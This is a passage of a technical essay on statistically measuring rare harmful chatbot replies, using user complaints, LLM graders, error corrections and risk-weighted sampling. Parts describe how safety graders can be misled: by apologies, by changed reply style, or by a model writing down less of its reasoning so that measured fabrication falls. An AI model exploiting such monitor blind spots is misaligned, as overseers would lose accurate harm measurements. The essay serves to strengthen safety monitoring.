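*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes how some recommender researchers have users rate randomly chosen items to learn how users' opinions affect whether they leave a rating. A chatbot developer can also ask for ratings at random. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shows users a short survey about how Claude is doing in the current session, and a setting controls the probability that the survey appears. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company records only the rating from the survey and asks separately whether it may look at the transcript. Users can also send a report with their conversation attached at any time.

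Random requests for feedback reach people who would never have looked for a feedback button. They also mean that some ratings are missing only because the user wasn't asked, and those are missing at random. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection. The carelessness was unrelated to infection, so treating those results as missing at random narrows the worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the other missing results.

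In the same way, the replies that a developer never asks about are missing by chance, and only unanswered requests remain a problem. If 10% of users answer and a perfect grader finds that 0.1% of the replies they were asked about are harmful, the true rate is between 0.01% and just over 90%. This range is narrower than the one for volunteered ratings but just as useless for estimating the rate of a rare harm.

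Non-response can bias requested ratings substantially. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) examined 8,880 customer-support sessions at a consumer-goods company, of which customers had rated only 6%. Average satisfaction was 3.62 out of 5 for the rated sessions, compared with 2.91 when GPT-4.1 scored all the transcripts. The exact gap is uncertain, because the model's scores correlated only about 0.65 with customers' own ratings, and Hong and Potteiger work for the company whose software produced the scores. Still, satisfied customers seem to have been more likely to answer, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan assumed the opposite for chatbots, so a developer can't safely guess even the direction of the bias.

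Even if every user responded, they wouldn't report harm they don't recognise or don't mind. Say the developer asks a million random users whether the last reply was harmful, and 100,000 answer. About five of those will have received a harmful reply. With the invented percentages used earlier for reading, recognising and objecting, 18% of users who received a harmful reply would report it, which here is about one person. If 0.1% of the other users wrongly call their reply harmful, perhaps because it was a refusal, they add 100 false reports.

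Asking users makes more sense for facts that the conversation doesn't contain. A grader can tell that a reply gave dangerous medical advice, but only the user can report whether they followed it and what happened next.

### Whether the bias cancels between arms

A developer who can't recover the rate of harmful replies in either arm may still be able to compare the two arms. Random assignment gives both arms similar users, who see the same button during the same weeks. A confirmed complaint is a thumbs-down on a reply that a grader then labels harmful. If users give a thumbs-down to the same share of harmful replies in each arm, such as 5%, halving the rate of harmful replies also halves the number of confirmed complaints, even if the developer doesn't know the share.

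This could save a lot of labelling. Detecting the halving takes about 47 confirmed complaints in the old arm, which requires around 19 million turns per arm. But the grader reads only the replies with a thumbs-down, about 94,000 per arm, compared with 940,000 when it labels random turns.

The percentage drop in confirmed complaints matches the drop in harmful replies only if the intervention doesn't change the share of harmful replies that users complain about. Suppose half of the harmful replies are blatant and get a thumbs-down 9% of the time, and the other half are subtle and get one 1% of the time. Removing all the blatant ones cuts confirmed complaints by 90%, while removing all the subtle ones cuts them by only 10%, yet both halve the number of harmful replies. Many safety changes probably work best on blatant cases, so the drop in complaints will tend to be larger than the drop in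 harmful replies.

Refusals can push total complaints in the other direction. If the new version refuses one extra harmless request in every 10,000 turns, and users give a thumbs-down to 5% of these refusals instead of the usual 0.5%, it gains about 4.5 thumbs-downs per million turns, while halving the harm removes only 1.1. A safer version would therefore get more complaints overall. Having a grader read the complaints solves this problem, but not the bias towards blatant harm.

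Morandi and Viswanathan expect rating behaviour to carry over from one model version to the next as long as the feedback interface stays the same. That seems too optimistic for a safety change, which is meant to alter the replies people complain about.

A biased survey can still track changes if its bias stays constant, but *Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence of large COVID-19 surveys, argues that Meng's correlation is no help in judging whether a survey can do this. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with official records of first vaccine doses between May and September 2021. The larger survey, with about 25,000 respondents at a time, overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, and the smaller one, with about 2,700 respondents, by 14 points. The larger survey's error varied from 25 to 45 points,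 so it could have shown a 20-point change when uptake hadn't changed. Running both arms of a chatbot experiment at once protects it from such drift, but not from changes in behaviour that the intervention itself causes.

### Complaints as warnings

Drug regulators face much the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects, and they use the reports to flag suspected side effects, not to calculate rates. Many countries set up national reporting systems in the early 1960s, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects. Stricker (2018) judges in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology* that these systems, together with the medical literature, have since been the most effective way to recognise new adverse reactions.

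The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that reports of side effects can't establish how often one occurs. Publicity and how long a drug has been on the market affect how many people report, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. The agency launched a new database for these reports in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), and uses it to publish lists of potential signals of serious risks.

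Regulators receive too many reports to rely on reading them all. The World Health Organization's database gained more than 2.7 million reports in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. Software therefore looks for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A chatbot developer could do the same with written complaints. If 2% of complaints about a new version mention medical advice, compared with 0.5% for earlier versions, someone should read the complaints that mention it. The new version may be giving worse advice, or people may be complaining less about other things.

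Complaints are also a good way to find failures that nobody expected. Users can describe problems that a grader's rules don't cover, and one confirmed example is enough to show that a problem exists. A sudden rise in complaints can serve as an alarm. If reports about self-harm normally average 20 a day and reach 60 the day after a release, chance is not a plausible explanation. A news story could be the cause, but the developer should start investigating before knowing whether it is.

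Ratings can help decide which replies to review first. With the thumbs-down rates in the earlier example, 50 in every 100,000 replies with a thumbs-down are harmful, ten times the rate in all traffic. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these replies would find about five harmful ones, while 10,000 random replies would usually contain none. This doesn't work when users like the harmful replies, as in many of the worrying conversations with Claude.

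Hospitals also depend heavily on voluntary reports, which miss many adverse drug reactions. *Utility of a Laboratory Alert System for Detecting Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency recommend adding dedicated monitoring programmes. These can, for example, search laboratory results for signs of a reaction, whether or not a doctor has reported one. A chatbot developer is in a better position than most hospitals or drug regulators, because its logs usually contain the replies and the exact number of turns. It can have a grader read a random sample of replies, including ones nobody complained about.

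## Labelling turns when the grader makes mistakes

A grader can label turns that nobody rated or reported, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful turns that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless turns that it flags. Because nearly all turns are harmless, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are harmful turns.

Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 turns, it flags on average 4.5 of the 5 harmful turns and 100 of the harmless ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged turns that are harmful, is only about 4%.

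Halving the harm removes about 2.25 of these 104.5 flags, or roughly 2%. Using the flagged rates instead of the true rates in the sample-size formula gives about 32 million turns per arm, compared with 940,000 for a perfect grader. The table shows how this depends on the false-positive rate when sensitivity stays at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 turns | Share of flags that are harmful | Turns per arm to detect the halving |
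|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 100% | 1.05 million |
| 0.001% | 5.5 | 82% | 1.4 million |
| 0.01% | 14.5 | 31% | 4.2 million |
| 0.1% | 104.5 | 4.3% | 32 million |
| 1% | 1,004 | 0.4% | 315 million |

Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 90% to 100% would only reduce the 32 million to 26 million.

### From a written definition to a grader

To turn a language model into a grader, the developer writes a policy that defines what counts as harmful, with examples and exceptions, and puts it in the model's prompt along with the reply to label. Experts on the policy label a set of replies, called a gold set, and the developer revises the prompt until the grader agrees with them closely enough. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a policy prompt of about 3,000 tokens, or several pages, and the model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. They look for wording that gives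 the lowest false-positive rate while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

The wording of a grader's prompt can greatly change the measured rate of harm. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grader prompts that shared one definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each prompt to grade six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across prompts, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no expert labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

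A grader may also ignore part of the definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as graders and found them about equally accurate with and without a written safety definition. When the researchers altered the definition so that over 15% of the labels should have changed, only about 5% did. The graders followed the altered rules more than twice as well when the prompt asked them to sort items into classes 1 and 2 and never mentioned safety. A developer with an unusual definition of harm should therefore include in the gold set plenty of cases that it labels differently from the common definition.

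The check against experts has to cover the label the developer plans to count. In *Blind Refusal*, a 2026 study of models that refuse to help people evade unjust rules, two reviewers checked 200 of a grader's decisions. They agreed almost perfectly with the grader on whether the model had refused (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.93), but much less on whether a reply was harmful (0.56 and 0.50). The grader labelled replies harmful more often than the reviewers did.

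### Why a good test score says little about rare harm

Gold sets usually contain far more harmful replies than real traffic, because a random sample would have almost none. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that its grader matched a human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, but warns against expecting the same accuracy across all replies, because the sample was deliberately balanced.

On a test set that is half harmful, the grader in the running example would have 95% accuracy, and so would a grader with a sensitivity of 92% and a false-positive rate of 2.1%. In real traffic, the second grader would flag 2,100 harmless replies per 100,000 turns instead of 100, and only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Measuring accuracy on random traffic doesn't help either, because a program that never flags anything is right 99.995% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the grader in the running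 example.

Gold sets are also too small to measure a low false-positive rate. If a set has 500 harmless replies and the grader flags none of them, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is still about 0.6%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the grader would raise about 600 false alarms per 100,000 turns, compared with 5 harmful replies.

Showing that the grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 harmless turns with no false alarms. A grader with a rate of exactly 0.01% would average three false alarms in that many turns. Estimating a rate of 0.01% to within 20% takes about 96 false alarms, and therefore about 960,000 harmless turns. Almost all unflagged turns are harmless, so the developer can run the grader on a random sample of about 960,000 turns and have people read only the 140 or so that it flags.

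The gold set has to be sampled from real traffic. Dobi and colleagues found that their grader's false positives typically fell close to the policy line and were rarely ordinary content. A gold set full of borderline content will probably overstate the false-positive rate, and one full of ordinary content, such as recipes and spreadsheet questions, will understate it.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because measuring it requires a collection of harmful replies that includes ones the grader misses. If the grader flags 45 of 50 known harmful replies, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is 78% to 97%. This range may be too high if the 50 replies came from complaints or red-teaming, since such cases are probably easier to recognise.

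### Correcting the flagged rate

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Let p be the harm rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and q the share of turns that the grader flags. The flags come partly from harmful turns and partly from harmless ones:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it for medical screening tests in 1978:

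p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, the flagged rate is 104.5 per 100,000, and false alarms account for 100 of these. Subtracting them and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 5 per 100,000.

The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate, f, can make the result badly wrong. If the true rate is 0.1% but the developer uses 0.09%, the corrected harm rate is 16 per 100,000. If the developer uses 0.11%, it is −6 per 100,000. An error in sensitivity has a much smaller effect. Using 90% when the true value is 80% makes the corrected rate about 11% too low.

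*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language-model graders, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. Suppose the developer estimates f from 100,000 harmless turns and finds 100 false alarms. The 95% interval for f is then about 80 to 120 per 100,000, and that uncertainty alone lets the corrected harm rate range from −17 to 27 per 100,000. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, which makes sense for a single report, but a developer who does this every week and then averages the results will overstate the harm rate.

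The same problem affects tests against a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate. A limit of 10 harmful replies per 100,000 becomes a limit of 109 flags per 100,000. With a true rate of 5, the grader produces 104.5 flags, so the test has to detect a gap of 4.5. If the developer knows the grader's error rates exactly, this takes about 4.2 million turns, compared with 260,000 for a perfect grader. If the false-positive rate is estimated from only 100,000 harmless turns, its uncertainty is larger than the gap, and even with unlimited grading the product would have only about a 7% chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call the performance lost by having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap". Their example uses a 25% limit on failures, for which 100 human labels can be useful.

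### Reading the flagged turns again

In a two-stage review, a person or a stronger model checks every turn that the first grader flags. A perfect reviewer would confirm 4.5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns in the old arm and 2.25 in the new one. Detecting this halving would take about 1.05 million turns per arm instead of 32 million, and the reviewer would read about 2,200 turns in total.

The first stage should flag generously, because a harmful turn that it misses never reaches the reviewer. A looser first grader with, say, a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1% would send the reviewer about 10,000 turns per million instead of 1,000. A language model can easily review that many, but a small human team may not be able to.

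*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) used this design to look for rare signs that programmers had misunderstood what a chatbot could do. A cheaper model with a deliberately permissive prompt flagged 2,080 possible cases, and a stronger model kept 1,039 of them. This avoided running the strongest model on everything, which would have cost about $2,000.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms in the running example, they add 5 false cases per 100,000 turns to the 4.5 real ones, which roughly doubles the measured rate. A second language model used as the reviewer may well make the same mistakes as the first. Even if it flags only 0.1% of ordinary harmless turns, it might confirm 30% of the false alarms, because those are the harmless turns that look most harmful. The experiment would then need about 10 million turns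 per arm.

Missed harm also accumulates across stages. If each of two stages catches 90% of the harmful turns it receives, the two together catch 81%.

People have to read turns that the first stage didn't flag to see what it misses. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) did this for 4,800 conversations that its pipeline had labelled non-toxic and not selected for review. Four were toxic, or 0.083%, with an interval of 0.023% to 0.213%. This is the share of unflagged conversations that were toxic. The paper calls it a false-negative rate, but that term usually means the share of toxic conversations that the pipeline missed.

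An error of that size would be very large for a rare harm. If 0.083% of a chatbot's unflagged turns were harmful, the grader would be missing 83 harmful replies per 100,000, about 17 times the total in the running example. In that example, the grader misses only 0.5 per 100,000, so people would have to read 2 million random unflagged turns to find ten harmful ones on average.

### Combining many automatic labels with a few trusted ones

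Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's labels for a very large number of turns and uses a smaller random sample, with trusted labels as well, to correct them. The estimate is

λ × (share of all turns flagged) + average of (trusted label − λ × grader's label)

where the average covers the sample with trusted labels, and each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the basic version, λ is 1, so the method starts from the flagged rate and subtracts the grader's average error. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader itself is biased. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the most precise result.

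*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Its variance formulas also show that either method may help little when the harm is rare. The table gives the number of trusted labels needed to measure a rate of 5 per 100,000 to within 20%. It assumes a grader with 90% sensitivity, unlimited automatic labels, and trusted labels on a random sample of turns.

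| Method | False-positive rate 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Rogan–Gladen | 48 million | 5.0 million | 690,000 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 39 million | 4.0 million | 580,000 |
| PPI++ | 1.8 million | 1.4 million | 510,000 |

When the grader's false-positive rate is 0.1%, the first two corrections are much worse than ignoring the grader. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader little weight. The best λ is about 0.04, close to the positive predictive value, so each flag counts as about 4% of a harmful turn. But PPI++ saves only 4% of the trusted labels. The grader is very useful only when its false-positive rate is well below the harm rate.

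Random sampling wastes most of the trusted labels on harmless turns that the grader has already labelled correctly. Labelling only the turns that the grader flags would take about 2,200 trusted labels for the same relative precision, but the estimate would leave out the 10% of harmful turns that the grader misses.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the trusted sample to resemble the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the rate of harm differs between the two. This difference does not bias the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided that the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both, so the correction can use a trusted sample with extra harmful cases.

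### When the errors differ between arms

If the grader makes the same errors in both arms, its false alarms add noise to the comparison but don't create a difference. However, a safety change alters how the model writes, which may change the grader's false-positive rate. In the running example, if that rate rose from 0.1% to 0.10225% in the new arm, the extra false alarms would cancel the drop in flags from halving the harm. If it fell to 0.09775% while harm stayed the same, flags would drop by 2%, as they would after a real halving. An experiment with 32 million turns per arm would then have an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement that didn't exist, and a larger one would make the false result look more certain.

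Refusals are one source of grader errors. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, had people judge 500 replies without seeing the grader's labels or knowing which model or defence had produced each reply. By their judgement, the grader had wrongly labelled 43 replies as harmful and three as harmless. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could do instead. This grader could therefore report a higher rate of harmful replies for a new version that explains its refusals than for an old version that simply declines.

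Other graders err in the opposite direction. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of a reply, changed nothing else, and asked 11 models whether the original or the apologetic copy was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the original by 49. The effect was smaller when the two replies came from different models, where the apology changed how often one model won by up to 15 points. Newer graders may do better. Still, the models that agreed best with human labels weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead, so a good score on a gold set doesn't rule out the problem.

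Changing the style of replies can also raise the share of harmful ones that a grader misses, by up to 24 percentage points in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). If sensitivity fell by that much in the new arm, from 90% to 66%, the number of confirmed harmful replies would drop by 27% with no change in actual harm. A second review of the flagged replies would not reveal this, because the reviewer never sees the replies the grader missed.

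Some graders read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. OpenAI's category for fabricated facts, for example, counts claims that the model identifies as untrue in its reasoning. If a new version wrote down less of its reasoning, the grader would have less evidence, and the measured fabrication rate could fall even if the model made up facts just as often.

Correcting both arms with one set of error rates can make the estimated difference between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from one grader put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate trusted labels for each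 model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) for each model, along with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A low J, or a J that differs between models, is a warning sign. But a high J gives little reassurance when harm is rare. In the running example, 96% of the flags are wrong even though J is 0.899. A difference in J of only 0.00002 between the arms would be enough to cancel the effect of the intervention, and a gold set of ordinary size could not detect it.

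A more practical safeguard is to have people review flagged turns from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. This removes most of the false alarms, whatever their rate in each arm. To test sensitivity, the developer can rewrite known harmful replies in the style of each version and check whether the grader flags both sets equally often.

### When the grader or the policy changes

A new version of the grader has new error rates. If an update raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the flagged rate would jump by 48% even though users received no more harm. Dobi and colleagues keep the grader's version fixed when the provider allows it and test every update on a gold set. When their measured rate rises suddenly, they relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to specialists before accepting that the rise is real.

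Running the old and new graders on the same stored turns shows how much of a change in the measured rate comes from the grader. If the grader is updated during an experiment, the developer should regrade all turns in both arms with one version. Williams and colleagues likewise finalized their grader prompts before a model's release and used the same ones afterwards.

A grader can become less accurate even if it doesn't change, because users invent new words. Alloula and colleagues tested graders on 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the graders' average F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) by 0.06. Without explanations, a grader could miss more harm each month, which would lower the measured rate.

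Changes to the policy also break the series. If a stricter definition raises the true rate from 5 to 8 per 100,000, the developer has to relabel older turns under the new definition before comparing months, which is possible only if it still has those conversations. Rewriting the grader's prompt may not be enough, because Alloula and colleagues' graders responded only weakly to changed definitions. If the grader changed only a third of the labels it should, the measured rate would be about 6, and the developer might conclude that the new policy made little difference. The gold set for a new policy therefore needs replies whose correct label has changed.

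## Choosing which turns to label

Measuring a rate of 5 per 100,000 to within 20% requires labelling about 1.9 million randomly chosen turns, nearly all of them harmless. A developer can use labels more efficiently by first giving every turn a risk score, an inexpensive automatic estimate of how likely the turn is to be harmful, and then labelling a larger share of the high-scoring turns.

Harmful turns will be heavily overrepresented among the labelled turns, but the developer can correct for this exactly because they set each turn's chance of selection. This isn't possible with user ratings. Statisticians call a sample a probability sample if every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

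### Weighting each label

Suppose a log has five turns, A to E, and only A is harmful, so the true rate is 20%. A classifier finds A and B suspicious, and the developer draws turns with these probabilities:

| Turn | Harmful? | Chance on each draw | Estimated rate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.4 | 1/(5 × 0.4) = 50% |
| B | No | 0.3 | 0% |
| C, D, E | No | 0.1 each | 0% |

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator averages the last column over all the draws. With m draws from N turns it is

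estimated rate = (1/m) × Σ yᵢ / (N pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the drawn turn is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is its chance of selection on each draw. Four draws that produce A, C, A and B give an estimate of 25%. A single draw gives 50% four times in ten and 0% otherwise, which averages 20%, the true rate.

The average stays correct even if the classifier is wrong. If E is the harmful turn instead of A, a draw gives an estimate of 200% one time in ten and 0% otherwise, which still averages 20%. But the variance of a single draw rises from 0.06 to 0.36, compared with 0.16 if all five turns are equally likely. A poor score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it, unless it gives a harmful turn no chance of selection, as when E can never be drawn and every estimate is 0%.

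The same reweighting works for other rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a fixed query, drawing replies from a less safe model to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful one.

### How many labels the risky turns should get

In the running example, suppose the top 1% of turns by risk score contain 90% of the harm. The harm rate is then 450 per 100,000 in that group and about 0.5 per 100,000 in the rest. The best way to split a fixed number of labels between the groups is a rule named after Neyman (*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, 1934). *TS-Neyman* (2026) states the rule as giving each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it.

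For a rare harm, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the rate. This gives 0.01 × √0.0045 = 0.00067 for the risky group and 0.99 × √0.00000505 = 0.0022 for the rest, so the risky 1% of turns should get 23% of the labels. If the top group holds a share t of the turns and a share c of the harm, the gain over random sampling is

1 / [√(tc) + √((1 − t)(1 − c))]²

The gain is the number of random labels that each chosen label replaces. The table gives it for a top group of 1%, assuming a perfect grader, independent turns and a score that works equally well in both arms.

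| Harm in the top 1% | Labels spent there | Gain | Labels to measure the rate to within 20% | Labels per arm to detect the halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1.7 | 1.15 million | 565,000 |
| 90% | 23% | 6.0 | 320,000 | 158,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 25 | 76,000 | 37,000 |
| 99.9% | 76% | 58 | 33,000 | 16,000 |

A sixfold gain makes the confidence interval about 2.4 times narrower for the same number of labels.

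The harm outside the top group limits the gain, because the developer still has to find it by nearly random sampling. If the score misses 10% of the harm, the gain cannot exceed 10, and if it misses half, the gain cannot exceed 2, even if the rest of the harm is in very few turns.

Developers can easily put too much of their labelling budget into risky turns. A turn in the top group is about 890 times as likely to be harmful as one outside it, but under the best split it is only about 30 times as likely to be labelled, because the labelling rate should rise with the square root of the harm rate. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the same square-root rule for individual items.

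Labelling in proportion to the risk itself would put 90% of the labels in the top group. The grader would find 81 times as many harmful turns per label as in a random sample, but the estimate would be no more precise. The remaining 10% of labels would represent 99% of traffic, so each harmful turn among them would count about ten times as much as in a random sample.

Unequal splits can also increase error when the scores are overconfident. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested them on 19 question-answering systems. Splits based on the scores cut the squared error by up to 49.5% and raised it by up to 71.7%, compared with giving each group labels in proportion to its size. In the worst case, the highest-scoring group's quota fell from 25 labels to five because the scores implied that its answers were almost certainly good, but people judged only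 77% of them good.

For a rare harm, nearly all of the reduction in variance comes from unequal quotas. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional quotas, which are sensible for common outcomes but would reduce the variance by only 0.4% in the running example.

### Harm among the low-scoring turns

A developer who labelled only the top group would measure 4.5 harmful turns per 100,000 instead of 5. The size of this error depends on how much harm the score misses, which the developer can learn only by labelling low-scoring turns. The error could also differ between arms if the new version words its harmful replies differently.

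Labelling very few low-scoring turns is almost as bad. Suppose the developer can label 100,000 turns but takes only 1,000 of them from outside the top group. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the 1,000 is harmful, in which case the estimate is about 4.5 per 100,000. Each harmful turn found among them adds 99 per 100,000. The estimates average exactly 5 per 100,000 over many samples, but nearly all of them are slightly too low and the rest are far too high.

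Even the best split leaves little direct evidence about missed harm. With 320,000 labels and a score that catches 90% of harmful turns, the grader should find about 336 harmful turns in the top group and one or two in the rest. There is a 29% chance that it finds none in the rest, in which case the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 4.0 to 5.0 per 100,000, as if the missed harm were known to be zero. It is safer to report an exact upper bound for the low-scoring group separately.

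This problem makes the 25-fold gain hard to rely on. The gain requires 99% of the harm to fall in the top group, which the 38,000 low-scoring labels in that design can't confirm. Even if all 38,000 turns are harmless, the upper limit from the rule of three is almost 8 harmful turns per 100,000 low-scoring turns, which is more than the overall rate. Showing that missed harm is below 0.5 per 100,000 takes about 600,000 labeled low-scoring turns, none of them harmful. The developer can collect these labels over several months if the traffic and the score stay much the same.

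False positives also matter more among low-scoring turns. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 250 low-scoring turns in the 320,000-label design, adding almost 100 per 100,000 to the estimate. A careful reviewer should check every flag in this group before it is counted.

As a safeguard, Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing part of the sample at random from all traffic. If 20% of draws are random, no turn can count for more than five times its weight in a random sample, and the variance can't exceed five times that of random sampling. Hesterberg generally made 10% to 50% of the draws random. Without some such limit, the variance of importance sampling can be infinite, according to Owen (2018) in *Monte Carlo*.

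YouTube's measurement of rule-breaking videos shows how much effort a platform may spend on apparently safe content. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes five groups of videos, four based on a risk score and one for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. YouTube revises each group's quota daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

Barnett's worked example has 4,000 sampled views and a violation rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk group has 80% of the views and gets about half of the sample. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a random sample, so each label replaces only about 1.7 random ones. (Google commissioned the assessment, and Barnett had no access to YouTube's underlying data.)

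### Effective sample size

With a sixfold gain, 100,000 chosen labels are worth about 600,000 random ones, which is their effective sample size. Analysts often approximate this figure from the weights alone, with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100. The formula gives 3.9, so the 100 labels are only about as informative as four equally weighted ones, because one label has about half the total weight.

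Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, which is false when they are based on a good risk score. For the best split in the running example, it gives an effective sample size of 78,000 for 100,000 labels, but the true value is about 600,000. The formula is useful for detecting extreme weights but not for measuring precision.

Dobi and colleagues demonstrated the danger of extreme weights with simulated posts at a violation rate of about 0.5%. Pinterest draws posts with a weight of

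views × (score^γ + ε)

where γ controls how strongly the score matters and ε is a small number that keeps every post in reach. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 2 the interval narrowed by a further 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but Kish's effective sample size collapsed to about 1% of the labels and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. It was therefore wider than with no score at all, despite 40 times as many violations.

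Their ε is too small to limit the weights much. In the simulation, ε was one millionth and the average score was about 0.2, so a post with a score of zero would count for about 200,000 times as much as it would in a sample based on views alone. Hesterberg's random share limits the weights better.

The simulation also tested an outdated score that had become much worse at separating violations from other posts. The interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate. Kish's figure barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in each sample.

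### Measuring rates every day

Pinterest has run this system daily for more than a year, with γ set to 1 and a language model as the grader. In three policy areas, the score raised violations per label by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. The precision gain can't be larger than these factors and may be much smaller, as the example of labelling in proportion to risk shows.

Dobi and colleagues also report typical label budgets and the smallest weekly changes they can detect with 80% power. They keep the absolute rates confidential, but the published figures imply rough minimums for those rates, shown in the last column.

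| Policy area | Labels a day | Detectable weekly change | Implied minimum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

The last column relies on their planning formula, in which the detectable change is about 0.76 times the half-width of the daily interval, both as fractions of the rate. Detecting the stated changes requires the precision of a random sample containing about 530 to 900 violations a day. Each label can replace at most 6.0, 11.4 or 10.8 random ones, so violations can't be rarer than the table shows, provided the published gains and budgets describe the same systems.

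Even the rarest of these would be about nine times as common as the harm in the running example. With 50,000 labels a day and a sixfold gain, a chatbot developer could detect a weekly change of about 39%, rather than 6%.

The planning formula, which Dobi and colleagues call a best case, also treats errors on different days as independent. If errors on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, the variance of a weekly average is 2.4 times as large as it would be with independent errors. The smallest detectable change then rises from 6% to 9.4%.

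Facebook's experience with rarer violations is less encouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) covers policies whose violation rates could be as low as 1 to 10 per 100,000. Facebook collected about 1,000 labels a day for each policy, and even with carefully chosen items, it could find no violations on many days.

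They pooled 30 days of labels, grouped items by score, and reported an upper bound instead of a single estimate. In a test at 30 violations per 100,000, 30,000 labels gave an interval about 40 per 100,000 wide, which is larger than the rate itself. Meta still reports only upper bounds for its rarest violations. It gives 0.04% of views as an example, which is eight times the rate in the running example.

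### Estimating harm in an experiment without labelling it

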